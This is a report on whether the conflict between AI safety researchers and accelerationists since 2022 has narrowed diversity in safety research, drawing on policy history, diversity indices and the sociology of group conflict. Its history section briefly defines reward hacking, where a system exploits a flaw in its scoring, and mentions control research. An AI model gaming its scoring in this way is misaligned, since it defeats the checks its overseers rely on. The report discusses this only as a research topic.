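# Does Factional Conflict Narrow Intellectual Diversity in the AI Safety Community?

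## The two camps and what intellectual diversity means

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, organisations and forum writers who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Since about 2022 it has been in open conflict with accelerationists, who argue that companies should develop AI faster and with few restrictions. The two sides have fought over control of OpenAI, a California bill, US federal policy and, in 2026, seats in Congress. This has become a factional conflict, meaning sustained public opposition between organised camps that each treat the other as an opponent to defeat.

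People under attack may close ranks. If AI safety researchers have done so, they may have dropped unusual lines of work, driven out colleagues with unusual opinions, or taught them to keep quiet. Intellectual diversity here means the number of approaches the community pursues, how evenly it spreads effort over them, and how much they differ. Whether this diversity has fallen is a separate question from whether the conflict reduced it. Money, hiring and the success of one kind of AI system were pushing researchers towards similar work over the same years, so a fall in diversity would not by itself show that the conflict was responsible.

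### Where the AI safety community came from

The founding worry came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. Both argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue unintended goals and be impossible to stop. They treated this as an existential risk, meaning one of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

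*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety's path from philosophy to engineering. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restated the worry as five problems that researchers could study in existing machines. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and another was scalable oversight, the supervision of work that people cannot afford to check in full. The other three were harmful side effects, safe exploration and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Several research agendas grew from this list, each a programme of work with a shared problem, method and view of what would count as progress. Alignment researchers try to give systems the goals their makers intend. Control researchers try to limit the damage a badly behaved system could do, and interpretability researchers examine what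 happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

Much of the early money and many of the recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Other recruits came from the rationalist movement, a group of writers on reasoning who gathered around Yudkowsky's forum, LessWrong.

The community has no single policy demand. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants to stop the race to superhuman AI, and Kaste (2025), reporting for NPR, presented him as a voice for people who say it is time to slow down. Dario Amodei also takes AI catastrophe seriously, but he runs Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most capable models and asks governments to regulate them. Safety advocates disagree bitterly over which approach is defensible.

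They also disagree about where the field ends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Much of that work belongs to the AI ethics community, which studies present harms of AI such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. Anyone who measures diversity has to settle the boundary first. Neither a broad nor a narrow count is wrong, but one that includes research on biased hiring software will show a far more varied field than one limited to catastrophic risk.

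### Who the accelerationists are

The name of the online movement "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is a jab at effective altruism. The movement began in May 2022, when a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announced it on Twitter. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes a mixed reception, with some readers pleased, some critical, and several wanting to know what e/acc was. *Forbes* later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

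In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), gave the movement a theory that starts from physics. They argued that life arose because matter under a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy, a process physicists call dissipative adaptation. The movement went from this to an economic programme, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises: everything good comes from growth, free markets organise a technological society best, human wants have no limit, and intelligence and energy use should keep increasing each other indefinitely. That paper is hostile to the movement, and it objects more to the belief that markets will steer technology than to the faith in technology itself.

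Few of the powerful people on this side talk about thermodynamics. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, adopted the e/acc label, as did Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Investors like these ask the government for light regulation and one set of national rules instead of fifty state ones. In the rest of this report, "accelerationists" means both the online movement and the investors and officials who want the same speed for commercial or national reasons.

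### The conflict from 2022 to 2026

The argument reached the general public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The first loud opposition came from researchers who worked on present harms, not from e/acc. As Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024), these researchers complained that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored damage that AI companies were already doing.

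Andreessen answered the safety camp in October 2023 with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". The British magazine Prospect quotes the manifesto's list of harmful ideas, which includes "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Prospect sums up his charge as the claim that whoever slows AI has the blood of future generations on their hands. In his list, Andreessen treats people who fear extinction and people who fear biased software as one enemy, regardless of what the two groups thought of each other.

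In November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Prospect described this as a contest between accelerationists and "doomers", people who think AI may destroy humanity. Two of the directors did have ties to effective altruism. But the board's statement didn't mention safety and instead said Altman had not been candid with the board, so the episode is weaker evidence of a fight over doctrine than its reputation suggests. Its effect on the conflict is clearer, since Molly White observes in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that the crisis brought the phrase "effective accelerationism" into the mainstream. White is critical of both that movement and effective altruism, which she regards as thin philosophical cover for the industry's usual impulses.

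By June 2024, the head of OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced systems had publicly resigned, and Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) was describing AI safety as a former consensus goal that had become an ideological battleground. The main fight that year was over SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, co-sponsored the bill, while Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

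Federal policy then shifted toward the accelerationists. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order setting safety duties for AI developers, and later that week he ordered agencies to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI. His administration later renamed the government's AI Safety Institute. But accelerationists did not get everything they wanted. Congress refused to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Trump then tried to achieve the same thing by executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. By March 2026, with elections ahead and voters uneasy, he was accepting some rules on the issues that angered people most, such as child safety and electricity prices.

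Both sides also set up super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna, as Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First, a network formed to counter it, followed some months later. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit but, as Sledge notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), required that none of the money go to elections.

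Leading the Future and Public First backed opposite sides in a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the combined total at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is hard to say what the accelerationists gained from their spending.

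After that the networks moved their money to safer races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In November most of the Republicans whom either network had backed in close races lost, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Democrats won control of Congress, which Chow, in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), attributes partly to public anger over data centres. Altman had already conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working. In late 2026 both camps remain organised and well funded, but the accelerationists' federal gains of 2025 are less secure than they looked, and the public has turned against the industry, largely for its own reasons.

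### Why two camps is too few

The writer Jasmine Sun calls that last group "AI populists". In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she described them as people who see AI as one more way for corporate elites to gather power at everyone else's expense. They oppose accelerationists, but few of them came to that view through Bostrom's work. Observers were already counting more than two sides in 2023. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), published that September on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, distinguished people who fear far-future risks, people alarmed by today's chatbots and deepfakes, and a third group concerned with business and national security.

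Individuals also cross the lines. Elon Musk, who generally opposes regulation, supported SB 1047. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* points to an AI bill that put Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, on the same side as the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren. Justen says he is not neutral, because he works for a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, but the Bannon–Warren alliance does not depend on his judgment.

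Bristow and colleagues make the most developed case against sorting people into two camps. They write mainly about AI ethics and AI safety, but in the published abstract they extend the argument to the dispute between e/acc and caution. They list many open disputes, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether freely downloadable models pose a serious risk, and whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction. A person's answer to one doesn't necessarily determine their answer to another, and many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype.

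Bristow and colleagues worry about what political scientists call ideological sorting, in which separate opinions collapse into rival bundles. Once sorting has gone far, an observer can guess someone's views on everything else from their view on open models. Mixed positions become rare, and so do "surprising validators", people whose agreement with the other side is persuasive because nobody expected it. Bristow and colleagues argue that stereotypes alone can cause sorting, as people adjust to the camp that others assign them. Their paper offers an argument and practical suggestions, but does not measure how far sorting had gone. In 2024 they judged that party politics had not yet wholly absorbed the divide. That still looks right two years later, since each super PAC network runs one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

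Sorting can make a camp uniform while society as a whole stays divided. Measuring this effect requires a more precise definition of diversity.

### Measuring diversity

Researchers who study science usually divide diversity into three parts, as Stirling did in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007). Variety is the number of types. Balance is how evenly the elements are spread across those types. Disparity is how different the types are from one another. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* adds the rule that diversity increases when any one of the three increases and the other two stay fixed.

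The simplest common index needs only the share of effort that each research agenda receives. Write pᵢ for the share of agenda i. Simpson's index of diversity is then

1 − Σ pᵢ²

The index is the chance that two researchers picked at random work on different agendas, if the same researcher can be picked twice. It is 0 when everybody works on the same agenda, and it rises towards 1 as people spread out over many.

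The index has no term for disparity, so three agendas that differ only in detail score the same as three that share nothing. The Rao-Stirling measure repairs this with a distance dᵢⱼ for each pair of agendas, from 0 for identical work to 1 for work with nothing in common:

Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Summing over all ordered pairs gives the average distance between two randomly chosen researchers. If every pair of different agendas is at distance 1, this equals Simpson's figure. *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* (Rafols and Meyer, 2009) describes it as a Simpson index with each product weighted by distance.

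An invented example shows why counting agendas is not enough to measure intellectual diversity. Suppose 100 safety researchers start out evenly split among four quite different agendas. The table compares that community with two forms it could later take.

| Community | Agendas | Researchers on each | Distance between any two agendas | Simpson | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
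| One agenda dominates | 6 | 75, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.8 | 0.425 | 0.34 |
| All agendas are similar | 5 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

In the second row, the community has gained two agendas, so a list of them would look more diverse than before, but both indices drop because three quarters of the people now work on the same agenda. The third row is more misleading. Variety is up, balance is perfect and Simpson's index has risen, but the average distance between two researchers has fallen by almost three quarters because the five agendas are so similar (five ways of testing one kind of model, say).

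The same arithmetic applies to sorting. If there are two yes-or-no questions, whether to slow AI down and whether to allow open models, and the four possible combinations of answers are equally common, Simpson's index for the whole population is 0.75. Among those who want to slow down, half favour open models and half oppose them, so that camp scores 0.5. If sorting is complete, everyone who wants to slow down also opposes open models and everyone else favours them. The index then falls to 0.5 for the population and to 0 for the slow-down camp, although an outsider listening to the national debate would still hear loud disagreement on both questions.

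These measures have weaknesses. Leydesdorff, in *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018), objects that the Rao-Stirling formula multiplies only two factors and so cannot capture three separate concepts. Variety and balance both enter through the shares, so a change in the total does not show which of them moved, and it is safer to look at the components as well. The analyst also chooses the categories, and treating all work on language models as one agenda, or splitting it into twenty, can reverse a result. Shares can also hide growth. If a community grows from 100 people to 1,000 while one agenda grows from 25 people to 50, the agenda's share falls from 25 percent to 5 percent even though its headcount has doubled. Whether that is a loss depends on whether one cares about the agenda's standing or its chance of finding something.

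Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) apply these measures to real records in *A narrowing of AI research?*. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints and sorted the abstracts into topics, using an algorithm that groups words that occur together. After discarding uninformative topics, they had 557. They counted two topics as close if both often appeared in the same paper. They calculated diversity in several ways so that their results would not depend on one formula. Weitzman's measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many people work on each, so a field in which nearly everybody does the same thing can score well if a few people do something very different. This makes it useful for studying heterodox views, which most of a community rejects but some people working on its problems still hold. Researchers can use Weitzman's measure to check whether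 such views survive, and Simpson's to check whether more than a few people are working on them.

### Three ways a community can narrow

A single word, narrowing, covers three different outcomes, and they leave different traces.

Research agendas can become alike even while researchers stay in the field and say what they think, if more of them choose the same problems and methods. This should appear fairly directly in publications and grants as lower balance or lower disparity.

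When people with heterodox views leave, the community becomes less diverse, but the world may lose nothing if they continue their work elsewhere. A researcher who moves from a safety organisation to a university ethics group and keeps the same research agenda has left the community under a narrow definition, but not under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. Identifying departures requires following people's careers, because you can't tell from a yearly count of papers whether someone left or changed their mind.

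People can also hold views without voicing them. Fear of attack or of losing support can lead people to censor themselves without any formal ban, which lawyers and sociologists call a chilling effect. Bristow and colleagues describe how it sustains itself through pluralistic ignorance, in which each dissenter keeps quiet because they believe nobody else in the community dissents. They withheld the names of people who had commented on their own draft, and some of their references, because the topic was sensitive. Their caution concerned the dispute between ethics and safety more than the one with accelerationists, and it does not prove that the commenters were afraid. Published records are nearly useless for detecting this kind of silence. Detecting it requires comparing what people say in public with what they say when promised anonymity.

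The three can also change in opposite directions. For example, the members of a safety camp might all state the same position on regulation while the research in its laboratories becomes more varied.

### What else could have narrowed the field

If the records show a fall in intellectual diversity, at least five causes besides the conflict could have produced it, and each would leave a different pattern.

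Concentrated funding is the most obvious way intellectual diversity could narrow without factional conflict. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians who might join the field, names four grantmakers: Coefficient Giving, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper doesn't present this list as complete, but the list is short for a field this size. Where a few grantmakers supply much of the money, applicants learn what those grantmakers like to fund. Research agendas would then grow or shrink with grant decisions, whether or not anyone outside was attacking the field.

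Shared founders and training would work more slowly. The same invitation sends beginners to two programmes, MATS and SPAR, which pair them with mentors for a first project, and mentors pass on their assumptions along with their methods. Critics have complained of the result for years. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes the community as dynamic yet insular, with common methods and overlapping funding networks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, warns of a risk of "epistemic monoculture" in a group that relies heavily on trust and reputation. If these critics are right, the community was uniform from the start, which is not evidence that its diversity has fallen. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that, after criticism of its homogeneity, the field took in technical work on governance and the study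 of whole systems in which AI is only one part. Criticism from the AI ethics community may therefore have broadened AI safety.

Employment in AI companies is a third possible cause of narrowing. Klinger and colleagues found that AI research with private-sector authors was less diverse but more influential than academic research. Company researchers concentrated on methods that need large amounts of data and computing power, and did less work on social and ethical consequences. Klinger and colleagues suggest that this is because firms prefer what they can soon deploy and organisations in the same industry tend to copy each other's routines. An employer can also punish dissent directly. Well before e/acc existed, Google opposed a paper on the dangers of large language models and later dismissed two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. If companies are the cause,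 the range of ideas should have narrowed more among safety researchers who work inside them than among those outside.

The success of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, could also have narrowed safety research. Klinger and colleagues describe how a technology that pulls ahead attracts investment, equipment and trained people, which puts it further ahead. They cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which each researcher does best by working on the leading technology, although everyone would be better off if someone kept working on the alternatives. Safety researchers have an additional reason to focus on the leading technology, since it makes sense to study the systems people are actually building. If this were the cause, we would expect a similar narrowing in AI research unrelated to safety. Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research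 had stagnated even as the number of papers soared. Their data end in August 2020, almost two years before the first e/acc tweet, so the conflict cannot explain that stagnation. However, they studied AI research as a whole, and safety research may have developed differently.

The last possibility is that researchers agree more because they have learned something. Dropping an approach that failed is progress. How far evidence could bring people together depends on what divides them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break 1,943 conclusions from Lex Fridman podcast interviews into their premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On existential risk, they had 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and causes rather than values, and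 they seldom disputed present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks lasting control is impossible, agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do. They disagree about questions such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether society could recover from a failure.

Disagreements of that sort can in principle be settled with time, and AI has changed enough since 2022 to have settled a few. Still, guests on one podcast are not the AI safety community, and Koçak and colleagues also mention an earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months and barely changed their views. Evidence seems to shift expert opinion slowly. If safety researchers had converged for good reasons, their views should have changed after identifiable results, in private as much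 as in public, and the views of well-informed outsiders should have changed too.

Conflict could still play a part alongside any of these causes, and it could act through some of them. A foundation might drop a topic because it has lost faith in the research, or because politicians have started attacking the topic. Both decisions would look the same in a grants database, but conflict caused only the second. Telling them apart requires dates and the foundation's stated reasons, and preferably a comparison with topics that nobody attacked.

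## What sociology predicts when a group has an opponent

Researchers disagree about how having an opponent affects a group internally. A long tradition holds that conflict unites members and makes them less tolerant of dissent. Others argue that opposition gives thinkers ideas to argue against and drives dissimilar groups into alliance, so a community under attack should become more varied. There is evidence for both views, and much depends on whether the judges are fellow members, the public or funders.

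### Closing ranks

The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Sociology of Conflict* (1904), compared a group at war to a fighter who has to pull himself together. In peacetime, members with different aims can avoid clashing by going their own ways. A fight forces them to act as one, so they must either put up with each other completely or part. Simmel gives the example of a school class planning a trick on its teacher. Most of the quarrels in the class go quiet, but a few pupils drop out because they refuse to be tied so closely to certain classmates. The group ends up with fewer positions inside it whether it unites or splits.

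Simmel argues that a large party can keep undecided members at its edge without harming its centre, but in a small party a single doubtful member threatens everybody. A small party in an acute conflict can even gain by losing people. After the British Whigs, already much reduced, lost their remaining undecided members in 1793, the few who stayed could follow a coherent and radical policy. Small persecuted groups also turn down friendly offers. Protestants outside the Church of England did this repeatedly in the late seventeenth century, according to Simmel because a partial concession would have tempted the less resolute to compromise.

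He also thought the effect wears off. Once Protestants no longer had an active Catholic opponent, they split into liberal and orthodox parties that fought each other.

The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that the effect of conflict on a group depends on how much of themselves members commit to it. Members who see each other constantly and commit themselves wholly often have reason for resentment, but they suppress disagreement because they sense that airing it would endanger the relationship. When disagreement finally breaks out, the stored grievances come out too. A long struggle with outsiders makes a group more like this because it requires members' full commitment. The group then tolerates only small departures from unity, and larger ones end in a split or in dissenters being forced out. When members commit only part of themselves, they quarrel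 about many things at once and side with different people on different issues, so no single dispute divides the whole group.

The AI safety community includes people at both ends of Coser's scale. Some share houses, employers, funders and friends with other members. Others are university computer scientists who publish on safety as one of several topics and have their social lives elsewhere. If Coser is right, the pressure to conform should be much stronger in the close-knit part.

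Simmel and Coser argued largely from historical illustrations, which are easy to find for a claim this general. In *Conflict and Cohesion*, Stein (1976) reviewed tests of the claim across sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science, and concluded that outside conflict increases cohesion only under some conditions. Cohesion is also different from agreement. *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), a later review, describes past work linking conflict to emotional bonds within the group, stereotypes of both sides and willingness to sacrifice for the group. People can have all of these and still disagree about research methods.

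### How groups judge their own deviants

Psychologists have studied more directly how groups treat dissenters. In 1988 José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens asked Belgians to rate a person who was either Belgian or North African, and either likable, neutral or unlikable. The Belgians judged the unlikable Belgian more harshly than the unlikable North African, and the likable Belgian more kindly than the likable North African. Psychologists call this the black sheep effect. In a follow-up experiment, it appeared only for traits that mattered to how the group saw itself. By this logic, safety researchers would judge a colleague harshly for eccentric views on whether AI is dangerous, but not for eccentric views on tax policy.

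The usual explanation is that a deviant member makes the group's norms look less certain, and the others protect their confidence in those norms by rating that member poorly. If so, the direction of the deviation should matter as well as its size. In *Pro-norm and anti-norm deviance within and between groups* (2000), Abrams, Marques and colleagues tested this with psychology students in Britain. They told the students that psychologists wanted no change in the number of asylum seekers the country let stay, while immigration workers wanted a 30 percent cut. Each student then judged six members of one of the two groups, four of whom held their group's usual view.

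Among the psychologists, one deviant wanted a 15 percent increase and the other a 15 percent cut, so both stood equally far from their colleagues. The students gave lower ratings to the one who wanted the cut, whose view leaned towards that of the immigration workers. They rated the one who wanted an increase about as well as the typical psychologists. They also gave a higher rating to an immigration worker who wanted a 15 percent cut than to the psychologist who held the same opinion.

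Members who go further than the group's norm are sometimes liked less than typical members. In another experiment in the same paper, on gender norms, people preferred typical members to both kinds of deviant, though they still found the member who overdid the norm more attractive than the one who went against it. *Anti-norm and pro-norm deviance in the bank and on the campus* (Abrams, Marques and colleagues, 2002) found a similar preference in a working organisation and among British and overseas students.

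Self-categorisation theory, which describes how people come to see themselves as group members, gives a reason for this. It holds that the most typical member of a group is the one who differs least from other members and most from outsiders. A member's score is their average distance from outsiders divided by their average distance from the other members. Suppose five safety researchers place themselves at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 (stop AI) to 10 (full speed), and three accelerationists are at 8, 9 and 10.

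| Researcher's position | Average distance from accelerationists | Average distance from other safety researchers | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.50 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.75 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.50 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.75 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.6 |

The researchers at 1 and 5 are equally far from their colleagues, so without an opponent for comparison they would seem equally atypical. When accelerationists are included in the comparison, the researcher at 1 is twice as typical as the one at 5, and the researcher at 2 represents the group as well as the one in the exact middle. The group's idea of its own position can therefore move away from the opponent without anyone changing their mind.

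None of these experiments varied the level of conflict, which is what matters for AI safety since 2022, but *United we stand* (Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois, 2010) did. Half of its Muslim Indonesian participants first read an article about intense fighting between Muslims and Christians in Indonesia, and half read something neutral. They then read an interview in which either a fellow Muslim or a Christian criticised Muslims. People normally take criticism much better from one of their own. The article about fighting removed that advantage by making readers more negative about the Muslim critic and the critic's comments. But it did not change how far they agreed with the criticism, or what motives they attributed to the critic.

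That last result matters for intellectual diversity because it suggests that conflict can make a view riskier to express without making anyone believe it less. The effect would be silence more than convergence. The evidence is thin, though. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, warn that the classic studies of criticism from insiders and outsiders mostly had too few participants to be reliable. Religious violence is also very different from an argument about AI policy.

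An economic game supports the same conclusion as the asylum experiment. Players in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by holding back, but everyone does worse if all hold back. When their group was competing with another, players spent more of their own money on punishing members who held back, but no more than usual on punishing those who cooperated. A researcher who uses a strange method but plainly supports the cause resembles a cooperator, so the group may not punish them.

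Whole organisations can be deviants too. Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues (2020), in *Collective deviance*, ran six experiments on groups inside larger camps, using attitudes to asylum and immigration in Britain and to taxes in the United States. In the first three, participants gave lower ratings to a group in their own camp that leaned towards the other side, and higher ratings to a group in the other camp that leaned towards theirs. In the last three, the deviant group was the participant's own, and participants rated it at least as highly as other groups in the camp.

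This fits the arguments over Anthropic. Safety advocates who want to halt development might see the company as leaning towards the other side because it builds frontier models, while its staff defend it. People inside one organisation could then hold an unpopular position for years, even if it had become hard to hold anywhere else.

People who expect disapproval may also keep quiet before anyone has punished them. *Expressing deviant opinions* reports three studies of group members whose opinions differ from the average. Those who differed in the direction of the group's ideal were more comfortable speaking up than those who differed in the opposite direction, partly because they wrongly thought their opinions were common. Ohio State University's *Extremists More Willing To Share Their Opinions, Study Finds* gives the example of moderately conservative Republicans, who may think that very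 conservative people represent their party because they hear those voices most. Discussion on a safety forum could likewise sound more alarmed than the forum's readers are, which would add to the pluralistic ignorance that Bristow and colleagues describe.

*Deviant but desirable* points out, however, that not every group tries to make its members uniform. AI safety draws heavily on the rationalist movement, whose members admire a well-argued unpopular opinion, so dissent may be a way of belonging. Packer (2008), in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, distinguishes people who challenge a group's norms to change them from those who have lost interest, and argues that strongly committed members may well be among the challengers. Open argument inside the safety camp therefore doesn't prove that loyalty has broken down.

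### Deciding who counts as a scientist

Peers can also exclude a colleague as unscientific, whatever side that colleague takes. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) described scientists as drawing the line between science and non-science to gain authority and careers, to deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and to protect research from political interference.

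One of his cases is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who drew the boundary of science differently for each rival, wherever it gave scientists the advantage. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and rested on observation when the rival was religion. He stressed its theory and its disinterested search for truth when the rivals were engineers and mechanics, who had practical success of their own.

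AI safety researchers have a similar incentive. When accelerationists call them doomers or cult members, they can point to benchmarks, experiments and published code. Researchers who make philosophical arguments about minds that do not exist yet are harder to defend this way, and colleagues might leave them off reading lists and conference programmes. Their work could get less attention even if they hold orthodox views about slowing AI down. But Gieryn explained how boundaries help scientists, and did not show that scientists draw them more tightly when attacked. The wish to look respectable to universities and journals would have the same effect without accelerationists.

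### Opposition as a source of ideas

The sociologist Randall Collins gives the strongest reason to expect the opposite. In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), he traced chains of teachers and pupils through the history of philosophy in several civilisations. He argues that new ideas come from negating existing ones, so a thinker needs somebody to oppose. Collins found that in every period that produced new ideas, three to six of these networks linked its creative figures to the next generation, and that where a single network dominated, it had stopped being creative.

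He calls this the law of small numbers. There is a lower limit because a position needs an opponent, and two quarrelling sides tend to provoke a third position. There is an upper limit because people can follow only a handful of positions in an argument. In *On the acrimoniousness of intellectual disputes*, Collins says that when there are too many, some become superfluous and fail to recruit pupils.

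Under the law, a new enemy will not necessarily make the safety community more inventive. If accelerationists, the AI ethics community and the safety community all compete for the same attention, each may get one place, and the schools inside AI safety may have to merge into a single "safety position". If safety researchers argue mostly among themselves, they have their own handful of places, and the accelerationists have little effect. Researchers also need an opponent whose arguments are worth answering, and a tweet about thermodynamics or an attack advertisement may not offer any.

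The law itself has problems. Collins counted schools that lasted more than one or two generations, and the conflict over AI is about four years old. The sociologist Steve Fuller complained that Collins's method reproduces the winners' own view of philosophy. Such a method would under-count schools that produced good ideas and then vanished. *What Collins's The Sociology of Philosophies Says about Sociological Theory* is more favorable about the role of conflict, but criticizes his account of individual behavior for ignoring how people interpret their situation. Network models, which simulate communities of researchers sharing evidence, are a separate way to study when disagreement helps.

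### Movements and countermovements

AI safety is a research field, but parts of it also lobby, campaign and fund candidates, as social movements do. Sociologists who study movements see organised opposition as a normal result of making progress. Mayer Zald and Bert Useem argued in 1987 that a movement with visible effects creates the conditions for a countermovement, after which each side adjusts its tactics to the other's. David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg (1996) named three conditions under which a countermovement appears: the movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some people's interests, and those people can find political allies. All three conditions held for accelerationists by 2024.

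Meyer and Staggenborg also argued that opponents pull each other into the same venues. When one side loses in a legislature, it tries the courts or another level of government, and the other side has to follow. The fight over AI policy has moved between Sacramento, Washington and Albany in this way. Policy staff who might have worked on many questions have to work on whichever bill is under attack, so their effort is less evenly balanced across questions even if nobody's opinion changes. Engineers who study the internals of models don't have this reason to change topic.

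This research also shows why comparing the field before and after 2022 can mislead. If success provokes opposition, the conflict arrived along with other effects of success, such as money, recruits and public attention. A field could gain research agendas from its new recruits and lose others to the conflict in the same year, and a count of all its agendas would not reveal either change.

Threat can also bring unlike people together. Simmel noticed that a common enemy creates alliances between people who previously had nothing to do with each other. Nella Van Dyke tested the idea on records of more than 2,600 left-wing student protests in the United States between 1930 and 1990. She found that local threats led groups within one movement to protest together, while larger threats that affected several constituencies led to joint protests across movements. Holly McCammon and Karen Campbell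 found that American campaigners for women's votes were more likely to ally with the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which fought alcohol, when they faced political setbacks than when they had political opportunities.

An alliance like that increases the variety of people working together, but it is less clear whether it increases the variety of ideas, since allies often agree to set their differences aside. Outside pressure can also break organisations up. Deborah Balser compared four movement organisations that had split, and traced the splits partly to repression, changes in political opportunity and relations with other organisations. A split leaves each half less varied, though the movement as a whole may keep all its variety.

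### Radical flanks and cautious patrons

Outsiders often don't forgive someone for going too far, even when fellow members may. A movement's radical flank consists of the people whose aims or methods its audience finds least acceptable. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines these effects as the harm or benefit that radicals' actions bring to moderates' reputation and effectiveness. His research on the American civil rights movement found a benefit. As Black militants became more prominent in the 1960s, outside donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the National Urban League.

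That history can't establish cause and effect, because radicals sometimes turn militant when moderates are already succeeding. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, therefore ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description stayed the same. The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics separately. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either to improve factory farms or to end all human use of animals, and its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and doused delivery trucks with blood. The climate change experiment had the same design.

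| Support for the moderate group | Other group used moderate tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate experiment | 69.31 | 73.15 |

The two experiments used different scales, but the gain in each was about 0.14 of a standard deviation, which is small. People saw the moderates as less radical by comparison, identified with them more and so supported them more. A radical agenda with peaceful tactics did not raise support for the moderates in either experiment, but it did reduce support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its agenda was radical, but only from 3.94 to 2.99 when its tactics were radical.

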